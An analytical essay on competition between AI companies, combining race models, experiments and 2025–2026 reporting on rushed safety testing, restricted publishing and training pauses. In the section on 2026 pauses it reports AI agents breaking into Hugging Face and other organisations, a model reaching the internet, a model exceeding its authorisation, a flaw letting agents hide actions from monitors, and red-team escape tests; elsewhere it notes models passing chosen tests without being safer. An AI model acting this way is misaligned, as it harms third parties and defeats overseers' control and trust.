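A simple calculation shows how a rival can make it better to guess on less evidence. Suppose each observation points to the right answer 70 percent of the time, and a player decides in advance how many to collect, then goes with the majority. Collecting five observations instead of one raises her accuracy from 70 to 84 percent. If a rival has a 3 percent chance of answering first during each observation, and the loser gets nothing, she does best to collect five. If the rival's chance is 10 percent, she does best to guess after one.

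The players behaved roughly as this reasoning suggests. Those who could lose the reward to a rival guessed on less data and were wrong more often than players rewarded for every correct guess. Tiokhin and Derex also tested whether competition increased effort, as its defenders expect, and found no clear evidence that it did. The experiment is good evidence that competition made the players less careful, but they were guessing for small sums in a short game and had no professional reputation to protect.

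In 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han ran an AI race game with a scenario closer to AI, but every participant had a rival. Participants recruited online played companies developing a technology. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Unsafe development was faster and paid more in every round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units. The winner could then lose everything she had earned in the race, and this risk rose with the share of rounds in which she had chosen unsafe development. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

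Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. The higher maximum made no significant difference. They also predicted that people who liked risk would choose unsafe development more often, but a separate test of attitudes to risk didn't predict people's choices.

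The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two participants who always chose safe development would tie and earn 59 units each. If one chose unsafe development once, she would finish half a step ahead. She could then expect about 103 units with the 60 percent maximum and 99 with the 90 percent maximum, so a single unsafe move was tempting in both groups. But if both chose unsafe development in every round, each could expect only 27 units with the lower maximum and 7 with the higher one.

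The findings about rivals come from exploratory analyses of 338 participants. The strongest pattern in the data was that participants who were level with their rival and had just played safe had nearly twice the odds of making an unsafe choice if the rival had just played unsafe. But each choice depended on everything before it, and a rival's unsafe move may have been a reply to an earlier one, so the figure doesn't measure how much one move caused the next.

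The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just played safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This estimate was barely significant in one full version of the analysis and not in the other. For participants who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated odds rose slightly with a lead.

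One rule of the game could also have encouraged participants who were behind to choose unsafe development. Only a participant who won or tied could lose her earnings, so someone far behind could collect the higher payment for unsafe development in each round at no risk unless she caught up. A real company, by contrast, can cause an accident even when it is behind.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

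In the best-known model of an AI race, careful and well-informed teams can still choose to run a high risk of disaster. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes it. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance that the world avoids a disaster in which everybody loses everything.

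Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B has 0.7. Both know this, and neither gains anything if the other wins. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.4. B could then choose 0.25, score 0.45 and win, with a one-in-four chance of avoiding disaster. B would take that gamble because it gets nothing by losing. A therefore has to reduce its safety to 0.2, the size of its lead, at which point B can no longer gain by undercutting it. The chance of disaster is then 80 percent.

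The danger is smaller if the teams care less about who wins. If B valued a safe victory by A half as much as its own, A could choose 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall to 60 percent. One way to make teams care less is a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any exceptionally large profits, because it reduces how much more the winner gains than the losers.

More teams make the race more dangerous. If a third team with a capability of 0.85 enters, A's lead shrinks to 0.05 and the chance of disaster rises to 95 percent. A new team won't always be this close to the leader, but the gap between the best two teams tends to shrink as more teams enter.

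Extra teams also raise the risk when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. Lowering safety slightly would improve a team's chance of winning but make a victory more dangerous, and at 0.5 the two effects cancel out. With five teams, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its caution is less likely to matter, and it chooses 0.2.

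The table gives the chance of disaster when no team gains from another's victory. The right-hand column is an average over all possible leads.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

When teams know how far apart they are, the race is more dangerous on average, because the leading teams are usually close together and cut safety sharply when they know it. This knowledge makes the race safer when one team is far ahead. A team that knows it has a lead of 0.8 can choose a safety level of 0.8, compared with the 0.5 it would choose without knowing its lead. But with two teams, the lead is above 0.5 in only one race in four.

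These percentages depend heavily on how much speed a team has to give up for safety, so they are not forecasts. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2 and full safety still subtracted 1 from a team's capability, two teams that knew nothing would both choose full safety, while two that knew everything would still face a 42 percent chance of disaster.

The harm in the model comes from companies knowing how capable their rivals are, so the model may still be compatible with Fernández Domingos and Han's advice, which includes more transparency and monitoring among companies. If a company could check that its rivals were keeping a promise to test their AI systems properly, it would have less reason to fear that being careful would make it lose the race. At present, AI companies are closer to the harmful kind of transparency, since they can try one another's released systems but can't watch the safety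 work behind them.

### Racing for something not worth having

In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, a disaster leaves a team no worse off than losing to a rival who gives it nothing. In reality, a company's owners and staff could lose much more in a disaster than by losing a race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows for this in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

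Splitting the same total resources among more firms increases both speed and risk, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well try to win.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reasoning to an extreme and concludes that rivals will race however large the catastrophe might be. For example, a firm might have an even chance of winning a prize worth 10, while AGI brings a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm would lose 1,000, whoever builds it. If the firm races, it can expect to gain 5 from the prize and lose 100 from the catastrophe. If it stays out and its rival continues, it gains nothing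 and can still expect to lose 100. Racing is better by 5, and would still be better by 5 if the catastrophe were a hundred times worse.

The firm can ignore the catastrophe when deciding whether to compete only if staying out would leave the risk unchanged. If staying out let the rival be more careful, and the risk fell from 10 to 9 percent, the firm would give up an expected gain of 5 but reduce its expected loss by 10, so it would do better to stay out. A small effect on the rival's behaviour can therefore matter more than the prize when the possible loss is very large.

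In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly and safely, its rivals have less need for speed and slow down too, which can leave them all better off. The promise has to be hard to break, because each firm would like its rivals to slow down while it continues at full speed. Bueno de Mesquita adds that the model could explain why AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. Rules that bind everybody would let a company be more careful without falling behind.

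Both models imply that fewer competitors would make the race safer. In the Chicago model, giving each firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Above the critical market size, more computing power makes AGI less safe. With few firms, it can make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety. A government that restricted chips in a market with two or three cautious companies could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

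UChicago Harris reports that the researchers see merit in limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, and in a public project that puts safety first. Limiting competition would also raise prices and give the surviving companies a great deal of power. The advice assumes that these companies would spend their extra resources on safety, which happens in the model but which nobody has observed.

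### From protein structures to AI models

Hill and Stein name several conditions that another field must meet to show the same pattern as structural biology. Researchers have to agree on which projects are most valuable, second place has to earn noticeably less than first, and extra time has to reliably improve the work. Frontier AI companies meet the first condition, since they all want more capable general models. The penalty for second place is less certain because the companies compete again with every new model. In the models of AI races, the prize for being first is much larger, which would be right if the first company to reach AGI could stay ahead for good.

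More time also helps some kinds of safety work more than others. Another month of testing will probably uncover some faults. But if making a model safe depends on an idea nobody has had yet, another month may achieve very little, so little would be lost by hurrying.

Quality is much harder to measure in AI. No measure comparable to the resolution of a protein structure applies to every model and is outside the developer's influence. A company can report how rarely its model gave dangerous answers in a test, but it often chooses the test, and its model may have learned to handle that kind of question without becoming safer in general. Biologists hurried even though other scientists could look up the quality of their structures, and an AI company has even less to lose by hurrying if its customers can't see whether it was careful.

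Whether a rushed model does lasting damage depends on how easily the company can repair it. The company can correct many faults in a chatbot with an update. But if a fault comes from the early stages of training, the company may have to train the model again, and if people have already downloaded the model, the company can't recall those copies.

A failure in AI can also hurt people who had no part in the race. Poor protein structures mostly harmed other scientists and the people who funded them, and in Fernández Domingos and Han's game only the participant who took a risk could suffer a setback from it. Suppose a precaution would prevent a one-in-four chance of an accident that costs an AI company 40 and other people 200. On average, it would save the company 10 and everyone, including the company, 60. If the precaution costs 20, a company that considers only its own losses would skip it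 even without competitors. If it costs 8, the company would take it, unless the delay also lost it customers worth more than 2 to a rival. Removing the rival would therefore make the company more careful only in the second case.

Rivalry can also make a company more careful, because dissatisfied customers can switch to a competitor. This pressure works best for faults that customers notice themselves, such as mistakes in their accounts, and much less well for rare faults that mainly harm other people.

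## What competition has changed in AI companies' research

AI companies seldom explain publicly why they move researchers between projects. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaked memos, unnamed employees and executives' essays. In some of these sources, a manager cites a rival as the reason for a decision. Others show only that the decision came soon after a rival's success, so the rival's influence is a plausible inference.

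### Code reds at Google and OpenAI

The best-known case began in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within weeks, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business, as Nolan recounts in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). In December 2022, *The New York Times* reported that Google had reassigned people from research, trust and safety, and other departments to build AI products. ChatGPT was plainly the cause, but it is much less clear what work the researchers put aside, so nobody can say how much the move set back other research.

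Three years later, OpenAI declared its own code red, and on 1 December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he told them to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that OpenAI temporarily moved people between teams and held daily calls about making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal.

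Fortune (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3 had just outperformed every other model, and that OpenAI had warned staff in the memo of economic headwinds from stronger competition. This is good evidence that rivalry caused the decision. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave a milder account at a Fortune conference a week later, describing the code red as a way to improve chosen areas of the models faster. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can focus on something because a rival is ahead in it. Neither account includes how many researchers moved, or for how long.

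OpenAI was counting on some of the postponed projects to help it break even by 2030, which suggests that immediate income didn't decide what the company worked on. Concern for later income could still explain the decision, because OpenAI can't sell advertising to users who have left for Gemini.

Google's experience in 2025 and 2026 suggests that trying to beat a rival in one area can lead a company to neglect another. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed several release dates in 2026, and three engineers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Nolan that it was late because Google had neglected coding. One of them said that in the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals were moving ahead on coding and agents. A Google spokesperson accepted that the company had to improve at coding and agents and said that its teams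 were working on both.

This resembles the crowding in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, since two companies were working on the problem that one of them had made famous. Google fell behind, but the damage to the field as a whole was smaller because OpenAI and Anthropic were working on coding all along. An engineer explaining the failure a year later also has hindsight about which problem mattered, which Google's managers lacked in 2025.

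### What Google DeepMind publishes

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says that the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers delayed some papers by up to six months and blocked others. Several outlets repeated the story, but their reports all rely on the same seven people.

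The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so by the time a paper delayed for six months appears, rivals may have found the method themselves or no longer need it. One researcher told the *Financial Times* that they could not imagine the company releasing "the Transformer paper" now, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. In that 2017 paper, Google researchers described the network design that OpenAI later used to build its GPT models.

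The scientists themselves attributed the limits to competition, which is stronger evidence of a link than timing alone. But competition explains some cases better than others. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company held back work showing its own models doing worse than others, and also work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Hiding its own poor results protects Google's sales, but hiding OpenAI's weaknesses helps a competitor, so Google may have feared retaliation or a public quarrel.

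Competition can speed up disclosure in science, but by these accounts it delayed disclosure at DeepMind and led managers to hide some unfavourable results, as the firms do in Akcigit and Liu's model. The reports don't cover individual scientists' choices, so it is unknown whether the limits on publishing changed what they studied. A scientist who wants to publish might avoid any subject close to Gemini, or leave for a university.

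### Testing times at OpenAI

The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave people to test new models for dangerous abilities and other faults. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but by 2025 they sometimes had less than a week. One current tester called this reckless. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says that the *Financial Times* spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, and that the tests had also become less thorough and had fewer resources.

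Eight people's accounts are decent evidence that testing became shorter. The evidence that competition was the reason is weaker, because the articles mostly mention competition with Google, Meta and xAI as background. Automated tests might do in days some of what people once did in weeks, and a model that differs little from its predecessor may need less testing than GPT-4 did. Competition is still a likely cause, since OpenAI had no close competitor while it was testing GPT-4 and had several by 2025. Separating these explanations would require a list of the checks that OpenAI ran on each model and the ones it dropped.

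Percentages for how much AI companies have cut safety testing circulate online, but they are unreliable unless they can be traced to a measurement. The *Financial Times* story, as reported by other outlets, gives testing times for particular models. Going from six months to one week is a cut of 96 percent, but that compares the longest test mentioned with one of the shortest, so it doesn't measure the change for the average OpenAI model, let alone for other companies.

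Google and OpenAI have both released AI products before publishing safety reports for them. Fortune reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that the report was coming. OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the equivalent document. A late report does not necessarily mean that a company rushed its tests, but outsiders cannot tell until the company publishes it.

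### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

Leike gave his reasons in public posts. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time, and his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A year later, Windows Central treated the report of shorter testing as support for his complaint.

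Leike's posts are good evidence of a conflict over computing power between safety research and products, written by the person who was losing it. He doesn't blame a rival in them. A company with no competitors might also prefer a product that brings in money this year to research that may matter in ten years, so the common claim that the race ended Superalignment is an inference. Competition also gave Leike another place to do similar research. He joined Anthropic within weeks, so his departure was a bigger loss for OpenAI than for the field.

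### Anthropic's promise and the pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The new policy explicitly ties pausing to competition, since Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its rivals.

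The change fits Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier. But an unconditional promise can reassure rivals that they have time to be careful, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A promise that lapses when the race is close gives them no reassurance when they most need it.

Even after this, companies held back training or releases at least six times between August and November.

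| Month in 2026 | Company | What it held back | What it gave as the reason, or what came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July |
| August | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
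| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, until 1 October | A research model had got onto the internet |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do |
| September | Meta | A Muse model (Meta disclosed the delay that month) | Safety and security concerns |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model, until January at the earliest | A wish for higher standards, with no incident |

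Nearly all of this comes from the companies' own statements about themselves. Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

OpenAI's August pause covered only reinforcement learning for models that the company meant to release. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI said that it had "incurred great cost", and outside experts estimated the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had "temporarily slowed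 the pace of scaling".

In its post, OpenAI describes examining each kind of research task to decide whether it could safely resume, and requiring stronger isolation for tasks that run model-written code. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company was introducing safeguards earlier in development. These changes in method may affect its research for much longer than two weeks.

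During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October. For those three weeks, a rival willing to slow down for as long as OpenAI did could not have known from any announcement that OpenAI had started again. Earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found flaws, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had repaired the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

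### Whether companies stop only after an incident

The pauses show that rivalry left at least some companies room to give up weeks in a close race. Few people hold the extreme view that it leaves none. The pauses are weaker evidence against the race models, in which companies usually keep some safety.

OpenAI might have paused in August, after the break-in, even if it cared only about its profits. A company whose agents have attacked another business faces angry customers, investigators and perhaps lawsuits, and another attack would make all of these worse. GPT-6.1 Astra is a somewhat better example of restraint, because OpenAI acted on test results before the model reached the public. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to act then too, since a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product.

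The pauses set each company back less because several companies were cautious at once. A company that stops for two weeks loses less ground if its rivals are also repairing their security. In August the technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to the yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, though he noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement.

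Anthropic's November delay is the main challenge to the view that companies stop only after an incident. Dario Amodei wrote that it was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research runs continued, and Amodei said they would recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

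Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the delay, pointing out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. The company went on releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. In October, before it told the public that the delay was responsible, it had disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its share sale as a risk that could slow it relative to competitors. The disclosure partly helps Anthropic's case, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, so the delay was probably real.

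Investors did not seem to mind the six-week delay. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that holds for its research in general, Anthropic lost as much progress from a six-week delay in late 2026 as it would have from a twelve-week delay in late 2025.

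No single incident triggered the delay, but it came after a frightening summer. Anthropic's own models had broken into other organisations a few months before, and the whole industry had spent the autumn discussing such cases. Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June is a clearer example, because it came before any of the summer's disclosures. In a post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei said this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

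The Mythos decision fits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model well, in which the leading team can be as safe as its lead allows. It also fits the February policy, under which Anthropic reserves caution for times when it is ahead. A hard test of the model would be a long pause, not prompted by an incident, by a company that was behind. Meta's delay may come closest, but little is public about its length or cause. At Google, which had fallen behind by August, Nolan's engineers described a reorganisation and sixty-hour weeks.

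Executives' statements about longer slowdowns also suggest that companies still take their rivals into account. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies. A Reuters analysis, relayed by the Greek site Reporter.gr, describes deep distrust between Altman and Amodei and raises the question of whether any company can risk slowing down first. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that they lose ground when they slow down. OpenAI's statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, praises commercial competition for driving progress and giving people choice, and also proposes shared safety standards.

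The cases of 2026 suggest that companies can still pause despite rivalry, but that rivalry limits how long and how much they pause. Incidents make a pause much more likely, though a comfortable lead may sometimes be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic adds to the competitive pressure by trying to lead, and that it could set a good example from second place.

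### Automating AI research

Companies have also chosen to work on making AI do AI research, which could change the race itself. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR's researchers believe that much of Anthropic's faster progress already comes from AI's help.

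An AI company can gain on its rivals by automating its own research. Suppose a company stops all other work for three months to build research tools that then double its speed. It catches up with an equally good rival after six months, and after a year it has made eighteen months' progress to the rival's twelve. A rival that expects this has a strong reason to build such tools too. Competitors also can't hire away automated researchers, which matters when companies are recruiting one another's best people.

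Competition isn't needed to explain the choice, though, because a company with no rivals would gain the same eighteen months of progress in a year. Customers pay for coding tools, and a model that writes good software is already useful for much of AI research. In its statement, OpenAI also cites faster scientific discovery, new treatments for diseases and better defence against cyberattacks. Some people want automation to improve safety. The Superalignment team, for example, planned to build an automated researcher that would work on controlling more capable AI.

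Rivalry probably has more influence on how soon a company uses a new model to help develop the next one. Lotz reports that, under an experimental rule Amodei has announced, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. The rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. Amodei also wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

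How much work a company loses by waiting depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait loses a little over two days' work and a 90-day wait loses 15. If it doubles the speed, the losses are 7 days and 45. A voluntary wait therefore loses little work while AI helps only a little, but it loses more as automation succeeds, which is when a company that is afraid of its rivals will be most tempted to shorten it.

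## What urgency does to AI researchers' attention, working lives and willingness to object

When a company decides to hurry, its researchers face a shorter deadline, a longer working week or an instruction to drop one project for another. Psychologists have studied how deadlines affect thinking, but mostly among office workers, students and people recruited online, so their findings may not apply to how researchers choose problems.

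### Attention under a deadline

The study with the setting most like a research laboratory is *Creativity Under the Gun* (2002), by Teresa Amabile, Constance Hadley and Steven Kramer. Every working day, 177 employees in 22 project teams at seven American companies filled in a diary, rating the day's time pressure from one to seven and describing something that had happened at work. The researchers searched more than 9,000 entries for signs of creative thinking. People were 45 percent less likely to think creatively on the most pressured days than on other days, and the effect lasted for another day or two. But they felt more creative when they were rushed, so a researcher who says she does her best work against a deadline may be wrong.

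Some people did stay creative under heavy pressure. They could usually spend much of the day on one problem without interruption, and they believed there was a good reason to hurry. Such days were rare. On a typical pressured day, meetings and sudden changes of plan broke up the work. OpenAI's code red could have produced either kind of day, since the order to postpone other projects would have cleared people's schedules, but the daily calls would have interrupted their work.

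The diaries can't show whether time pressure caused people to have fewer ideas. A team may be short of time because its project is going badly, and a failing project may produce few good ideas anyway. The study suggests that a hurried researcher will have fewer new ideas, perhaps including ideas for different problems, but the employees were working on projects their companies had already chosen, so the diaries contain no direct evidence about how people choose problems.

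In *The Mere Urgency Effect* (2018), Meng Zhu, Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee reported five experiments on how people choose between tasks. In one, students could do a short task for three chocolates or a similar one for five. More students chose the three-chocolate task when that offer was due to expire sooner, although they had enough time to do either. People who thought of themselves as busy were more likely to make this mistake, and drawing attention to the rewards made it less common.

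A small loss of this kind can grow if urgent tasks keep arriving. Suppose a researcher has a twenty-week project worth 40 points, with no deadline. Every Monday she is offered a task worth 1 point, due that Friday. Taking it delays the project by only a week, which seems harmless. But if she takes one every week, after twenty weeks she has 20 points and hasn't started the project.

Zhu and colleagues deliberately made the deadline irrelevant in their experiments, but deadlines often matter in research. A scientist who postpones a result may lose credit for being first, so it can be sensible to choose a problem that a rival is about to solve. The experiments are a warning about cases where she would choose differently if she compared the value of that problem with the alternative. For example, an AI researcher might spend a month raising a model's score before a launch and put off finding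 out why the model fails. A good research manager could prevent that, but the students in the experiments had no manager.

Time pressure can also affect how people choose between familiar and unfamiliar methods. In *Time Pressure Changes How People Explore and Respond to Uncertainty* (2022), Charley Wu and colleagues gave players four options whose average payoffs they had to learn by trying them. Players had unlimited time in some rounds and 400 milliseconds per choice in others. Under the time limit, they were less inclined to explore options they were unsure about, paid less attention to the options' expected rewards, and repeated their previous choice more often. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a reasonable way to save mental effort.

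The experiment applies better to the many small decisions inside a project, such as which setting to change after a failed run, than to the choice of the project itself. A scientist with a three-month deadline has far more than 400 milliseconds to consider an alternative, so the result does not establish that hurried scientists stick to methods they know.

### Long hours and frightening work

In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, had gone on sick leave with stress. The newspaper also reported that staff were in counselling and morale had suffered, according to *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박* by the Korean broadcaster SBS. They blamed tight schedules for testing models before release and the rapid spread and growing abilities of AI. The Ukrainian outlet Babel adds that four people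 described the effect of the testing deadlines.

AISI is a public body that sells nothing and has no obvious rival. If companies' release dates set its deadlines, competition between those companies can still exhaust its staff. More testers or earlier access to models would help.

They would do much less for people who are afraid of what they are testing. A former AISI researcher told the *Financial Times* that specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were particularly alarmed by recent advances. A Google DeepMind employee said that making AI safer felt like an impossible task, and that many people were leaving or taking sick leave. The employee also mentioned uncertainty about how people would use the technology, and cited a dispute at Google in April over classified military work. Someone who objects to military uses of AI would still object if Google had no competitors and its staff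 worked normal hours.

Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* relays another remark from a former AISI employee, who said that people who believe they are working on the world's most important problem can create a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. This is plausible, since it is hard to refuse to work a weekend when a colleague thinks lives depend on it.

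Lilian Weng appears to have left Thinking Machines Lab because of her workload. Weng, a former vice-president of OpenAI, helped found the company in 2025 and left in July 2026. According to Dagens PS's *Hajpade startupen tappar medgrundare*, she said that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life and could not sustain the stress and workload. She did not name an illness, and planned to look for a more predictable job in AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* that she returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps to build better AI. Her choice of subject makes it unlikely that she left because she feared the technology.

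Dagens PS groups her departure with those of two other senior people, but their cases are weaker evidence. Fidji Simo of OpenAI gave up her full-time post as a chronic illness, POTS, got worse, and Greg Yang of xAI reduced his work after a diagnosis of Lyme disease. Long hours may make such conditions harder to live with, but people in unhurried jobs get them too.

HuffPost Greece reports that more and more technology companies want staff to work up to 72 hours a week, or 12 hours a day for six days, but it doesn't name any of them. There is better evidence for 60-hour weeks at Google, including Sergey Brin's memo and engineers' accounts.

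We can't calculate a rate from these individual cases. The *Financial Times* counted more than a dozen senior researchers who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind over two years while expressing concerns about safety. That number would mean more if we knew how many senior researchers the companies employed and how many left for other reasons. To find out whether AI work is unusually stressful, a survey would have to ask people in other demanding jobs, such as surgeons or academics on short contracts, the same questions.

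Long hours and fear don't fully explain why some people leave. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and planned to study poetry. The New Indian Express' *AI insiders warn of existential risks and human cost* quotes his letter on "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". But he also wrote that the world was in danger from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. Hieu Pham, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote that he felt an existential threat from AI and asked what would be left for people to do. He later left and, according to SBS, warned that work on extremely intelligent systems had damaged people's mental health.

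### Why people stay

Money is the easiest to document of the reasons AI specialists accept long working weeks. HuffPost Greece lists high pay and stock options first, followed by the chance to take part in a technological revolution and the fear of missing it. Companies also pay in shares that staff receive only if they stay long enough. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the minimum at Anthropic is six months, so a new employee who loses faith after four months has a strong financial reason to stay until then.

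Other people stay because they believe in the work, including some who think it may end in disaster. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly. His account may be accurate, but like Rotblat's list of his colleagues' motives, it comes from someone who left explaining why others stayed.

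There is less evidence about the influence of colleagues. Loyalty to Oppenheimer probably kept some people at Los Alamos, and trust in colleagues may lead people at an AI company to stay with a doubtful project longer than they would if they judged only the project. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI do what people intend) at Anthropic, answered Coxon publicly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as saying that the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

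### Would somebody worse take the job?

Many people in morally doubtful jobs tell themselves that a less scrupulous person would replace them. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered work on chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the laboratory will hire a man who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. Williams thought that anyone who judged only by results would have to tell George to accept. He thought this left out something important, because George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't for the other man's.

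The argument can also fail when judged only by total risk. Suppose an AI researcher's technical work adds 10 points of risk a year and her objections to careless decisions remove 4, for a net of 6. If her replacement would be just as able but remove only 1 point, the net would rise to 9, so she should stay. But if the replacement would be less able, adding only 6 points and removing 1, the net would fall to 5, so she should go. With these numbers, staying is better only if the replacement's work would add more than 7 points. A researcher who uses this argument therefore assumes that the company can easily match her skill but not her caution.

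The assumption about skill is doubtful for the best researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* calls good AI researchers nearly irreplaceable and worth tens of millions of dollars each. That is a blogger's judgement, but the salaries companies offer suggest that managers agree.

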